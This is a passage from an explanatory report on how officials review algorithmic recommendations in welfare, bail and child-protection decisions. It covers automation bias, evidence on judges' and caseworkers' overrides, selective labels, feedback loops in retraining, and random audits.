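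*AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers, so most of its experiments must have used weaker models than the best ones of late 2026. The error condition suggests that reviewers will have less to correct when models are stronger, which fits the negligible gain that Agarwal and colleagues calculated for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Dividing the work between a person and software is more promising than having the person repeat what the software did. In the 2026 analysis, experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task had better results on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory, and these experiments may also differ from the others in other ways. At the housing office, the software could compare tax records while the caseworker asked employers about discrepancies.

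### Explanations

An explanation should help a reviewer see when a recommendation is based on a mistake, but it can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier experiments in which explanations increased over-reliance on the AI, and others in which they reduced it because checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the task alone.

The statement "declared income is lower than the tax figure" would make the flag seem justified to Brandt's caseworker, while a list of Brandt's wages by month would be quick to check.

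The two meta-analyses seem to disagree about explanations. The 2024 one found no significant effect, while the 2026 one found that people gained more from AI when it came with explanations. But that gain is relative to people working alone. If the AI is usually right, an explanation that persuades people to accept everything will raise their accuracy, even if they correct fewer of its mistakes. The 2026 result suggests that explanations help people use AI more effectively, but it is not evidence that they make people better overseers.

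Explanations do not necessarily help people learn which systems to distrust, either. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they were told how the algorithm worked and had used it for several rounds. The article also gives examples of successful oversight, such as drivers who took over from autonomous cars in dangerous situations and chatbot users who easily spotted false statements. Those people could see the danger or already knew the facts, but a caseworker looking at a "high risk" label often has neither advantage.

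### Judging before seeing the advice

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think about the case for themselves.

Reducing over-reliance does not always reduce errors, because people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up when the software is right. Suppose that judging first raises the reviewer's hit rate from 40% to 50%, but also raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 7%. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the reviewer now corrects 50 of them but introduces 63 new errors, so the total number of errors rises from 105 to 113. An experiment has to report both rates to show whether the procedure helps.

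Even if the first judgement doesn't improve the decision, it records what the caseworker thought without the software. The office can later use this record to see how often the recommendation changed a caseworker's mind and whether the change was for the better.

### Training

The evidence that training helps reviewers catch errors is mixed. Sterz and colleagues report inconsistent benefits from training overseers and from showing them how confident the system is. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* found that expertise in the subject did not protect people from the shifts in judgement that a system's design can cause.

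The content of training probably matters more than its length. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong, which people can miss because of poor training, inattention or lack of motivation. Showing caseworkers twenty files with duplicate wage entries gives them a cue to look for, which telling them to "think critically" does not. But these examples will not help them with an unfamiliar kind of mistake.

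A general warning about automation bias could backfire by making people suspicious of every recommendation, and so raise the false alarm rate along with the hit rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs, and notes that their first experiences with it strongly shape their later behaviour. An office might therefore start new caseworkers on old files with known answers, including some that the software got wrong.

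### Volunteers and accountable officials

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what such policies expect of them. Defenders of human review could object that much of this research tested volunteers. Someone who earns a few euros for judging invented cases has little reason to try hard, whereas an official has professional training and may have to answer for a mistake.

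Some findings support the objection. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who feel accountable examine decisions more thoroughly and use more information, which weakens automation bias. The cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public did. In the 2026 meta-analysis, workers recruited through online task platforms benefited less from AI than other participants did, although participant type made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis.

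But more accountable people are not necessarily better at every part of the job, since the cadets still rejected a lot of good advice. The professionals in the European experiment, who worked in hiring and lending, also did poorly. However, they had the artificial task of predicting how many sums a stranger could do in five minutes, which years of interviewing applicants do not teach.

Accountability can also make review worse if supervisors blame officials only for missed fraud. Officials work under pressures that experiments can leave out. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance on the algorithm, and a caseworker with forty files a day faces both.

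The better reason to doubt that these results carry over to offices is that participants had less information than officials can get. In the European experiment, the researchers limited the models to facts that the professionals could also see, so a reviewer could beat the system only by weighing the same facts better, which statistical models are good at. Brandt's caseworker could ask for a payslip that the software had never processed, and an official with enough time to do so might have a much higher hit rate than a volunteer. Only real cases, such as those in courts and child protection, can show whether officials use what they know to correct more errors than they create.

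## What officials' overrides do in courts and child protection

Bail is one of the few settings in which researchers can check officials' overrides against what happened next. A judge sees an algorithm's recommendation and decides whether to release the defendant until trial, and the court later records whether the defendant returned. Using such records from a large mid-Atlantic city, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that overrides made decisions less accurate for 90% of judges. The version published in 2025 reports the same figure.

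### Comparing a judge with an algorithm

The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. At this stage the law gives judges the narrow task of releasing most defendants while limiting misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. For each defendant, the judge receives a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for each kind of misconduct. The top score for a new arrest triggers a recommendation to detain, which happens in about 16% of cases. The report also contains information that the algorithm doesn't use, such as the person's address, a description of the charges and any warnings from the officer who prepared it. Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing, which usually lasts less than five minutes.

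The judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release. Slightly more than half of the overrides were still harsher than the algorithm's recommendation, because it recommended release much more often than detention.

An override does not prove that the judge disagrees with the algorithm about risk. Some judges simply want to release more people, or fewer. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

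effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at that judge's release rate

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of the 80 go on to commit misconduct. The algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest scores. If the judge released 70 of those, the court knows how they behaved, but nobody knows what the other 10 would have done, because they were in jail. (This is the problem of selective labels, outcomes known only for the cases on which earlier decision-makers chose to act.)

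To estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigns judges to cases almost at random within a given shift. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of people, but some judges release far more of them than others. For all defendants below a certain score, the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate and extended the line to 100%. The line's value at 100% estimates how much misconduct there would be if judges released everybody below that score, including the people they had detained. Repeating this for many scores gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

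The judges' discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people, and only 10% did better than the algorithm. The 69% estimate has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points either way. The average increase is estimated much more precisely, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent crime.

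The researchers also estimate that 14.7% of defendants would have committed misconduct if the court had released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those the judges chose to release. If these figures are exact, the judges detained people who were safer than average. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but even if the rates were equal, detaining one defendant in six would not have made the released group safer.

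### What the better judges did differently

The judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the other judges did, at similar scores and for people who looked similar in the data. Their performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, so their success was not just luck.

The difference seems to come from how judges used facts outside the algorithm. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a poor guide to risk, and too little to the pretrial officer's warnings, which are a better one. They also overreacted after hearing a case in which somebody on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence. They then detained more low-risk defendants, which did not detectably reduce misconduct. In a survey, they placed far more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better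 judges emphasised mental health, drug use and whether the person could afford bail. The better judges were also more likely to order treatment or counselling instead of money bail.

Years of experience, sex, race, party and legal training did not predict who did well. Former police officers were less likely to be in the "high-skill" group. That was the only clear result among eight traits, so it could be a coincidence, although it held up with a second measure of performance. The grouping is also rough. The "low-skill" group contains judges with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, and the "high-skill" group contains everyone else, so it may include some who did slightly worse than the algorithm.

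About a third of the judges produced smaller gaps between white and non-white defendants of equal risk than the algorithm would have. The more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, which is evidence that the less accurate ones weren't giving up accuracy to treat people more equally.

### A recommendation as cover

A change in Kentucky made it possible to test whether adding a recommendation to a risk score affects judges' decisions. *Algorithmic Help* (2023), from the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous, explains that judges there already saw each defendant's predicted risk. From June 2011 they also received recommendations, but only for cases below a certain score. The predictions stayed the same, so any sudden change in judges' decisions below that score must come from the recommendation.

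Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. The recommendations told judges nothing new about the defendants, so Albright suggests that they reduced judges' liability for mistakes. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to a recommendation they followed, but takes the blame if they had no recommendation or went against it.

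The rule for cut-offs shows how strong this effect could be. If a judge treats a release that goes wrong as 9 times as bad as an unnecessary detention, the judge should release only people whose risk is below 10% (1 / 10). If a recommendation takes enough blame off the judge to reduce the 9 to 4, the limit rises to 20% (1 / 5), even though the judge's view of the defendant has not changed.

Recommendations to detain also affect judges' decisions. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates dropped by nearly 14 points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detain. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive partisan election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so following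 the algorithm more often under public scrutiny did not make their decisions more accurate.

The effect on racial gaps is less settled. The mid-Atlantic figures compare judges' decisions with those of an algorithm alone, but a court deciding whether to adopt one would want to know how judges decide with and without it. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe earlier research on that question, including work on courts, as limited and mixed. The evidence is better for the child-protection hotline they studied.

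### The Allegheny hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help decide which reports about children to investigate. State law requires an investigation when a report alleges abuse as defined by statute. For other reports, most of them about neglect, a call screener recommends whether to "screen in" the family for an investigation or "screen out" the report, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

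Screeners could already look up a family's history in the county's data warehouse, which holds records from child protection, courts, jails and other services. They had little guidance on how to use it, and nobody could check whether they had looked. They also never learned what happened to the families afterwards, so they had little chance to improve.

The tool uses these records to give every child in the household a score from 1 to 20, which predicts whether a court would order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigated. The screener sees only the highest score. Race is not an input. An earlier version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county dropped that target because high scores could reflect outcomes other than serious abuse and neglect, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*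 (2024), a review by the county's human services department.

For most reports, the screener sees the score and decides what to recommend. If the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screener sees "High Risk Protocol" instead of a number, and the default is to investigate. Screening the family out then requires a supervisor's explicit approval. If the score is below 11 and no child is under 12, the tool recommends screening out, but the screener can choose to investigate without special approval. Overriding the tool therefore takes more effort when the screener wants to screen a family out than when the screener wants to investigate. This is a defensible choice by the county, which has made it harder to overlook a possibly endangered child than to investigate a family unnecessarily.

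The tool is still in use. In 2026, Rittenhouse and colleagues described the third version, introduced in July 2019, as the most recent. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* publicly describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Strictly, the score estimates the likelihood of removal, which is the authorities' response to harm and depends on their judgement.

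### Wrong scores and racial gaps

Two early studies of Allegheny's screening tool still shape the debate about human review, although both concern older versions. After the launch, the county discovered that a fault had caused some inputs to be miscalculated, so screeners had been seeing wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) used this as a natural experiment. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues' summary, screeners' decisions moved closer to the scores after the launch, but screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong.

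Screeners were less likely to follow the tool's score when it was wrong, which is encouraging evidence against automation bias. The setting helps explain this, since screeners had read the allegation and could look up most of the information the tool used, so they could notice when a score looked odd. But the errors were often mild, and the finding doesn't show that screeners caught them. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found no evidence that experienced workers were better at compensating for the fault.

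In 2022 Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone, and concluded that the workers reduced racial disparities. Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that this comparison is hypothetical, because the county never intended the tool to work without workers. They instead compared decisions made with the tool with those workers had made before it existed.

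The study covers almost 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, workers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a report involving a Black child than one involving a White child. Afterwards, that gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among otherwise similar reports with the same score, it fell from 6.4 points to 3.3. The gap in removals within three months of a report fell by about half. Most of the change came from families with high scores, where the default applies.

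The two findings are compatible because they have different baselines. One is that workers using the tool can produce a smaller gap between Black and White families than the tool would alone, and the other is that they can produce a smaller gap than workers would without it. If both are right, workers using the tool treat Black and White families more equally than either would alone.

The county could have narrowed the gap by missing more endangered children, so Rittenhouse and colleagues also checked the errors. They found that false positives and false negatives both fell for Black and White children. However, they defined these errors by whether a child was later removed from home, so the measure depends on decisions by the same child-protection system. The study also compares periods before and after the tool's introduction in 2016, so something else that changed that year could be responsible,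 although racial gaps had shown no separate trend before then. Two of its three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped develop the tool.

### Two randomised trials

A randomised trial avoids the problem of comparing different years. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran one covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, with a tool from the same developers. Teams of about five social workers there discuss each report until they agree on what to do, and they investigate about 30% of families. The researchers randomly assigned households so that teams could see a score for some families and not for others. A family kept its assignment if somebody reported it again.

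The score ranked children reasonably well. Given one child who was later removed and one who was not, it ranked the removed child higher about 76% of the time. But it did not use the current allegation, because the state's servers did not hold that text. A child with no history could therefore have a low score despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate. The workers' training included examples like this so that they would not decide by the score alone.

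Grimon and Mills measured the results with hospital records, which neither the tool nor the social workers had produced. Children whose families the teams discussed with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations. This average change is small because most children in the trial were never going to be seriously hurt, but the share with extremely bad outcomes fell by about 60%. The fall in the index is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the analysis of extreme outcomes was not in the original plan. The results are promising, but a second trial could easily find a smaller effect.

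The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or more families with high scores. They chose differently within each group. According to Grimon and Mills, the score saved the teams from having to piece together a family's history, and the discussion notes suggest that they paid more attention to recent changes. The tool predicts how likely a removal is, and the workers could consider whether a visit would help. For example, a family with twenty old reports may be at high risk but gain little from another visit, whereas a new partner in the house may be a good reason to go now.

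Teams that had the score also investigated fewer Black children with low scores, and there was no detectable increase in harm. Black children made up about 4% of the sample, so this finding is tentative.

Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the tool than the tool would have done alone. No families had their cases decided by the tool alone, which the law would not have allowed, so this estimate depends on statistical modelling. It is weaker evidence than the comparison between teams with and without the score.

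*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports another trial, with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. In this one, supervisors received the score to help them decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and racial gaps did not appear to widen. Fewer reports are probably a good sign, but reports could also fall because children moved to foster care are no longer at home, where neighbours might notice a problem, so hospital records are a better test.

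Both trials had good results, but officials responded to the scores differently. In Northampton, they did more for the children with the highest scores, as the designers of a risk score would expect. In Colorado, they did not, and someone who counted only how often teams followed the score might have concluded that it had no effect.

### What caseworkers said about the scores

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of recorded team discussions about 207 reports in Douglas County, also in Colorado, soon after the county introduced a similar tool. The teams spent about twelve minutes on each report. Those with access to the tool were told to form an initial view before opening the score.

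When a score matched their view, the caseworkers said that it "makes sense" and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of anyone questioning such a score. Scores in the middle had almost no effect. One caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed the percentage of children at each score who were later removed, which would have made a 12 easier to interpret, but the teams discussed only the score.

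When an extreme score contradicted their judgment, caseworkers usually explained why they thought the tool was wrong. They said that it relied too much on old reports, gave too much weight to alcohol, or lacked data showing that a social worker was already visiting the family. Many of these explanations were sensible. For example, one team screened out a family with a score of 19 because the county had already investigated the old problems behind the score. But some caseworkers thought that parents' criminal records had raised a score, when this tool did not use them. Their three hours of training had left many unsure what data the tool used.

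Only two decisions changed because of a high score, both from screening out to some form of follow-up. In one, a team could not explain a child's cuts with certainty and looked at them again because of a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 led a caseworker to contact colleagues who already had an open case on the child. Only some of the 207 reports came with a score, so the two changes are a larger share of the scored reports than of the total, though still a small one.

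The researchers also found no relationship between the scores and the teams' decisions, and take this to confirm that the tool rarely changed anyone's mind. This evidence is weak, because scores could influence a team in both directions, or a team could investigate high-scoring families for its own reasons. The transcripts are better evidence, although the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them.

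The order of work may help explain why this score changed so little when the one in Grimon and Mills's trial seems to have helped. In Douglas County, the teams formed a view before they opened the score, so it could only match or contradict what they already thought. In the trial, a team member read out the allegation and looked up the score before the team deliberated. At that point, the team can use the score to guide its discussion without anybody having to admit a mistake. Neither study tested whether the order matters, and asking people to judge first also has advantages, but an agency could easily try changing the order.

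### Why the results differ

The hotline workers had much better information to add than the bail judges did, so their better results don't by themselves show that social workers are more skilled at overriding algorithms. The hotline workers read a current allegation that the tool never processed, often from a teacher or a doctor who had seen the child. The bail judges had an address, a charge sheet and perhaps a warning, and they usually decided without asking the defendant anything. The few judges who did well show that even this information was useful, but most judges would have done better to ignore it.

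Officials also face different incentives. A recommendation protects a judge who follows it, an election makes detention safer for the judge's career, and Allegheny's default makes it more work to leave a high-scoring family alone. In Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor might overturn its decision to screen out "because of the score". These pressures all change the decision without giving the official new information about the person.

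Experience did not predict which judges did well or which Allegheny screeners could compensate for wrong scores, so letting only senior staff override the tool would probably achieve little. Discussion may help more, since the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial reduced inequality more when larger teams used it. Team members can ask each other why an address should matter, but nobody asks a judge who works alone.

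Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure outcomes. Bail studies count missed court dates and arrests, and arrests depend partly on where the police look. Studies of Allegheny count removals, which the child-protection system itself brings about. A family that nobody investigates is less likely to have a child removed, even if the child is in danger, so the lack of a removal does not prove that screening the family out was right. Hospital records avoid this problem but miss neglect that never leads to a hospital visit.

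Bail judges and social workers also have different aims. The law required the bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is fair to evaluate their decisions on that basis. Social workers must consider risk, but also whether an investigation would help and how it would affect the family. If researchers had evaluated the Colorado teams only on how well they predicted removals, the teams might have seemed to perform as badly as the judges.

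### When a few overrides help

In many offices, officials can depart from the standard rule only occasionally, because there are few places to give away or because a supervisor would question frequent exceptions. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this limit as a budget. In the model, two households need one place in supported housing each period. By default, the place goes to the household in greater need. A caseworker may instead give it to the household that would benefit more, but only a limited number of times.

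The best policy is to use an override only if it gains more than the caseworker could expect to gain by saving it for later. Suppose a caseworker has one override for two weeks, and each week there is a 50% chance that the default is the better choice. The table compares two invented offices. In both, an override gains 10 points on average when the default is not the better choice.

| | Even gains | Uneven gains |
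|---|---|---|
| Gain from overriding a poor default | Always 10 | 2 in nine cases out of ten, 82 in the tenth |
| Expected gain from saving the override for week two | 5 | 5 |
| Best policy in week one | Override any poor default | Override only for a gain of 82 |
| Expected total gain from the best policy | 7.5 | 8.85 |
| Expected total gain from using the override at the first chance | 7.5 | 7.5 |

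In the office with even gains, waiting to override has no benefit. In the other office, a patient caseworker achieves 18% more than one who overrides at the first opportunity, because a few cases matter far more than the rest. Pokharel and colleagues prove that multiplying all the gains by the same amount doesn't change when to override, so the timing depends on how unevenly the gains are spread. A housing office where one placement in fifty prevents a disaster should want its caseworkers to save their overrides for that placement.

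Pokharel and colleagues examined whether real caseworkers behave as if overrides were scarce, using records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in an emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which offers more support and has fewer places. No algorithm advised them, so the researchers trained a simple decision tree to reproduce the caseworkers' usual choices and counted decisions that differed from the tree's as overrides.

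Caseworkers made exceptions about as often whether or not places had recently become free, but the exceptions shifted towards whichever kind of housing had space. When transitional housing was the usual choice, the odds that a caseworker would send someone to a shelter instead were 19% lower for a typical rise in the number of households leaving transitional housing in the previous week. Exceptions were also more common on Mondays, which might mean that caseworkers use their discretion early in the week or that people who had waited all weekend were in a worse state.

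The records do not show whether the exceptions helped anybody. The model assumes that caseworkers know what each household would gain, but the bail study casts doubt on that assumption. A small number of overrides is valuable when a judge can recognise the rare case the algorithm gets wrong, and a strict limit would waste some of that skill. But if a judge's overrides do worse than a lottery, saving them for later delays the harm without preventing it.

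## How human decisions return as training data

When an official overrides a recommendation, the record of that decision can influence many later cases. An office that retrains its model takes the labels from its own files, which show whom officials investigated, what they found and which recommendations they rejected. The files contain no findings on people whom officials did not investigate, so every choice about whom to investigate also limits what the next model can learn.

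### What 100 investigations reveal about 1,000 people

Suppose officials investigate 100 of 1,000 benefit recipients and find 40 violations.

| | Investigated | Not investigated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 40 | Unknown | Unknown |
| No violation | 60 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Officials picked these 100 recipients because they looked suspicious, so the 40% rate of rule-breaking among them cannot be applied to all recipients. The overall rate is 4% if nobody else broke a rule and 94% if everybody else did. Both extremes are implausible, but officials cannot narrow the range from the files alone.

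The same gap distorts tests of a model. Suppose the other 900 recipients in fact include 45 violations, and the office tests a new model.

| | Investigated | Not investigated | All recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations the model flags | 32 of 40 | 9 of 45 | 41 of 85 |
| Rule-abiding recipients it flags | 18 of 60 | 43 of 855 | 61 of 915 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 80% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 5% | 7% |

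The office can calculate only the first column. In that column, the model seems to miss only a fifth of violations because it is good at recognising the kind officials already look for, but it really misses half. Its false positive rate looks much higher than it is because even the people in that column who followed the rules had something odd in their files.

Courts face the same gap with detained defendants, which *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) described using bail decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that release may also depend on payment, so the labels can leave out people too poor to pay. Judges also act on facts that nobody records. If a judge releases the one defendant whose sister promises to drive him to court, the data show only that someone with his criminal record came back. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans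 make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) says the core problem is that the data for judging a new system come from the decision system it is supposed to improve.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but are hidden from labels that come into being only after a favourable decision. Welfare offices have one advantage over courts here, because undeclared income exists whether or not anybody looks and an office can still check for it, whereas a court cannot find out whether a detained defendant would have missed a court date.

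### Two districts in an urn

A model influences its own future training data when its scores direct investigations and the labels from those investigations are used to retrain it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls this an ML model feedback loop, and notes that the loop does not arise if cases enter the training data regardless of the decision.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, use an urn to show what such a loop can do. One police officer covers two districts, A and B. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in A and black balls for crimes recorded in B. Each day,

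1. the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the district of that colour and puts the ball back,
2. the officer finds a crime with a probability equal to that district's crime rate, and
3. if the officer finds one, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose both districts have a crime rate of 10% and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The table shows one possible run. It omits days when the officer finds nothing, because the urn doesn't change on those days.

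| Recorded crime | Red balls (A) | Black balls (B) | Chance that the officer goes to A next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| First, in A | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Second, in A | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Third, in B | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Fourth, in A | 4 | 2 | 67% |

After two early finds in A, the officer goes there more often and so makes more finds there. As the urn fills up, each new ball changes the proportions less, so the effect of early luck lasts. Ensign and colleagues use a known result to show that the long-run share of red balls follows a beta distribution that depends only on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, and there is a 40% chance that one district ends up with at least 80% of the visits. With 20 red balls and 10 black ones, A will on average get two thirds of the visits for ever, even though the districts are identical, which the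 officer would have discovered by choosing between them with a fair coin.

If the crime rates differ at all, the urn eventually sends the officer only to the district with the higher rate. Ensign and colleagues give the example of 10% and 11%. By a rough calculation, an urn that starts with equal numbers of each colour would need billions of recorded crimes at those rates before the 11% district got even 90% of the visits. With rates of 10% and 20% and ten balls of each colour, the 20% district would typically reach that share in fewer than 900 recorded crimes, although visits in proportion to crime rates would give it only two thirds.

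The researchers also ran a version in which old records gradually disappear, using estimated drug offences in Oakland, California. In a simulation of the two districts with the most recorded incidents, the top district should have received 57% of the police, but the simulation moved towards sending all of them there. Adding crimes that residents reported made the split less extreme but still wrong. The simulations use a simplified police force and make the generous assumption that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go.

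### Loops that hide a risk

A feedback loop can also make people look safer than they are. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a score for the risk of blood clots that prompts doctors to treat patients with high blood pressure. The treatment works, so fewer of these patients fall ill, and a model retrained on the results underestimates the danger of high blood pressure. Retraining may then settle on a stable but useless score. If a patient's risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, the score might settle at about 30%, which prompts a weaker treatment that brings the risk down only to 30%. A child-protection model could go wrong in the same way if visits to high-scoring families prevented removals.

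*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example of how wrong a lending model can become. Every applicant would repay, but the lender approves only one type, a tenth of applicants. The approved applicants all repay, and a model retrained on their loans gives that type the highest possible score and the other nine tenths the lowest. The model is artificially simple, with a single number that can raise one type's score only by lowering the other's, but nothing in the lender's own data would reveal the mistake.

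### Rotterdam's yearly retraining

Rotterdam's welfare model had the elements of such a loop. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients* entry states that the city redeveloped the model every year because new investigations had produced new data, and that it invited the highest-scoring recipients to an interview. The entry is unreliable on some points, since it states that the model did not process age, which was the model's most important input. Its account of retraining, however, agrees with what the city told Lighthouse Reports, which was that the training data included cases the model had selected, along with cases from random checks and from campaigns on particular themes.

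The city could skip people it had recently investigated. That spared some individuals a second interview, but the model could still direct investigators to similar people the next year. The random checks did more to limit the feedback loop, because they added some cases to the training data that had not been selected by score. Nobody has published a comparison of the yearly models that would show whether the loop made them worse.

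### When approvals and overrides become labels

An office can also train a model on officials' decisions instead of investigators' findings. This has an advantage, because officials know things that outcome data don't record. A child-protection screener may rightly send somebody to a family that needs help, even though no court will ever remove the child.

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, try to keep this knowledge without the noise. Their method first predicts officials' decisions and checks whether each prediction depends on many officials or only a few. Where almost all officials decide alike, the new model learns from their decision, and elsewhere it learns from the recorded outcome. In records from a child-abuse hotline, this improved precision for cases that screeners treated as high-risk but a model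 trained to predict removals from the home did not.

The researchers tested the method on data from emergency patients, paired with invented triage decisions. They measured how often a model ranks a patient who needs priority above one who does not. Random guessing would get this right 50% of the time.

| Invented triage staff | Learning from outcomes only | Combined method |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable on some patients, random on others | 80% | 86% |
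| Half of them turn away all women | 80% | 82% |
| All of them turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 80% | 81% |
| All of them turn away all women | 80% | 60% |

The method limits the effect of a prejudice that only some staff hold or that staff apply inconsistently. If all staff share a prejudice and always act on it, the method treats it as expertise, much as Dawid-Skene does with a bias that annotators share. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking whether the new labels change how often the model selects each group, but even a large change could be a correction rather than a sign of prejudice.

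Brandt's office would face this problem if it reused overrides as training data. If one caseworker releases a payment after confirming that a hotel's payroll office was slow, and another releases one because the applicant seems respectable, both files get the label "no investigation needed".

Approvals are more dangerous as labels because there are so many of them. In the month when the auditors checked everything, 95 of the office's 135 flags were wrong. If caseworkers had overridden only 7 of those and the office had counted the rest as confirmed, its records would show 5% of flags as wrong instead of 70%. Retraining on those records would teach the model to repeat 88 of its mistakes.

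*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how a language model's suggestions change human labels. It had 410 online annotators assign themes to excerpts from community conversations, some working alone and others seeing labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. The suggestions did not save time, but annotators felt more confident and adopted many of them. When the researchers used these labels as the standard, the language models scored significantly better than they had against labels from people working alone. Annotators with suggestions failed simple attention checks no more often than the others, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation. Some of the changed labels may have been improvements, since the themes were open to interpretation, and newer models would make better suggestions. Even so, labels influenced by a model's suggestions are not an independent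 test of that model.

Trust in a model can also make its decline harder to detect. In one simulation in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), monitoring took substantially longer to detect that the model had become inaccurate when clinicians treated nearly everyone above a predicted risk of 50% and hardly anyone below it. In another simulation, with a different pattern of errors, their trust made little difference.

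### Random investigations

The most direct remedy is to investigate some people chosen at random rather than by a score or an official. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does this on a large scale. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the IRS randomly chose about 15,000 tax returns a year, with set numbers from different income groups, and examined them almost line by line. The agency broke the loop by training its main risk model on these returns and keeping the results of its far more numerous targeted audits out of the training data.

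Random selection avoids bias in whom auditors examine, but auditors can still miss evasion. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) warns that even the random audits understate evasion by people with high incomes. A model trained on these audits may therefore underestimate how much high earners evade, because they are better at hiding money.

Random checks burden people who have done nothing wrong. At Brandt's office, 10 of the 865 unflagged applications contained undeclared income, so randomly checking them would disturb more than 85 honest households for each case of undeclared income found. A fair office would pay households on time while checking them and would not visit their homes without a further reason.

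Henderson and colleagues looked for a cheaper mix of targeted and random audits. In tests on past IRS audits, auditing only the returns with the highest predicted yield brought in plenty of money but gave a badly biased estimate of how much tax the whole population owed. Even a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias. They also proposed giving every return some chance of an audit, with a higher chance for risky ones, and then correcting the estimate for these unequal chances.

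### Weighting by the chance of selection

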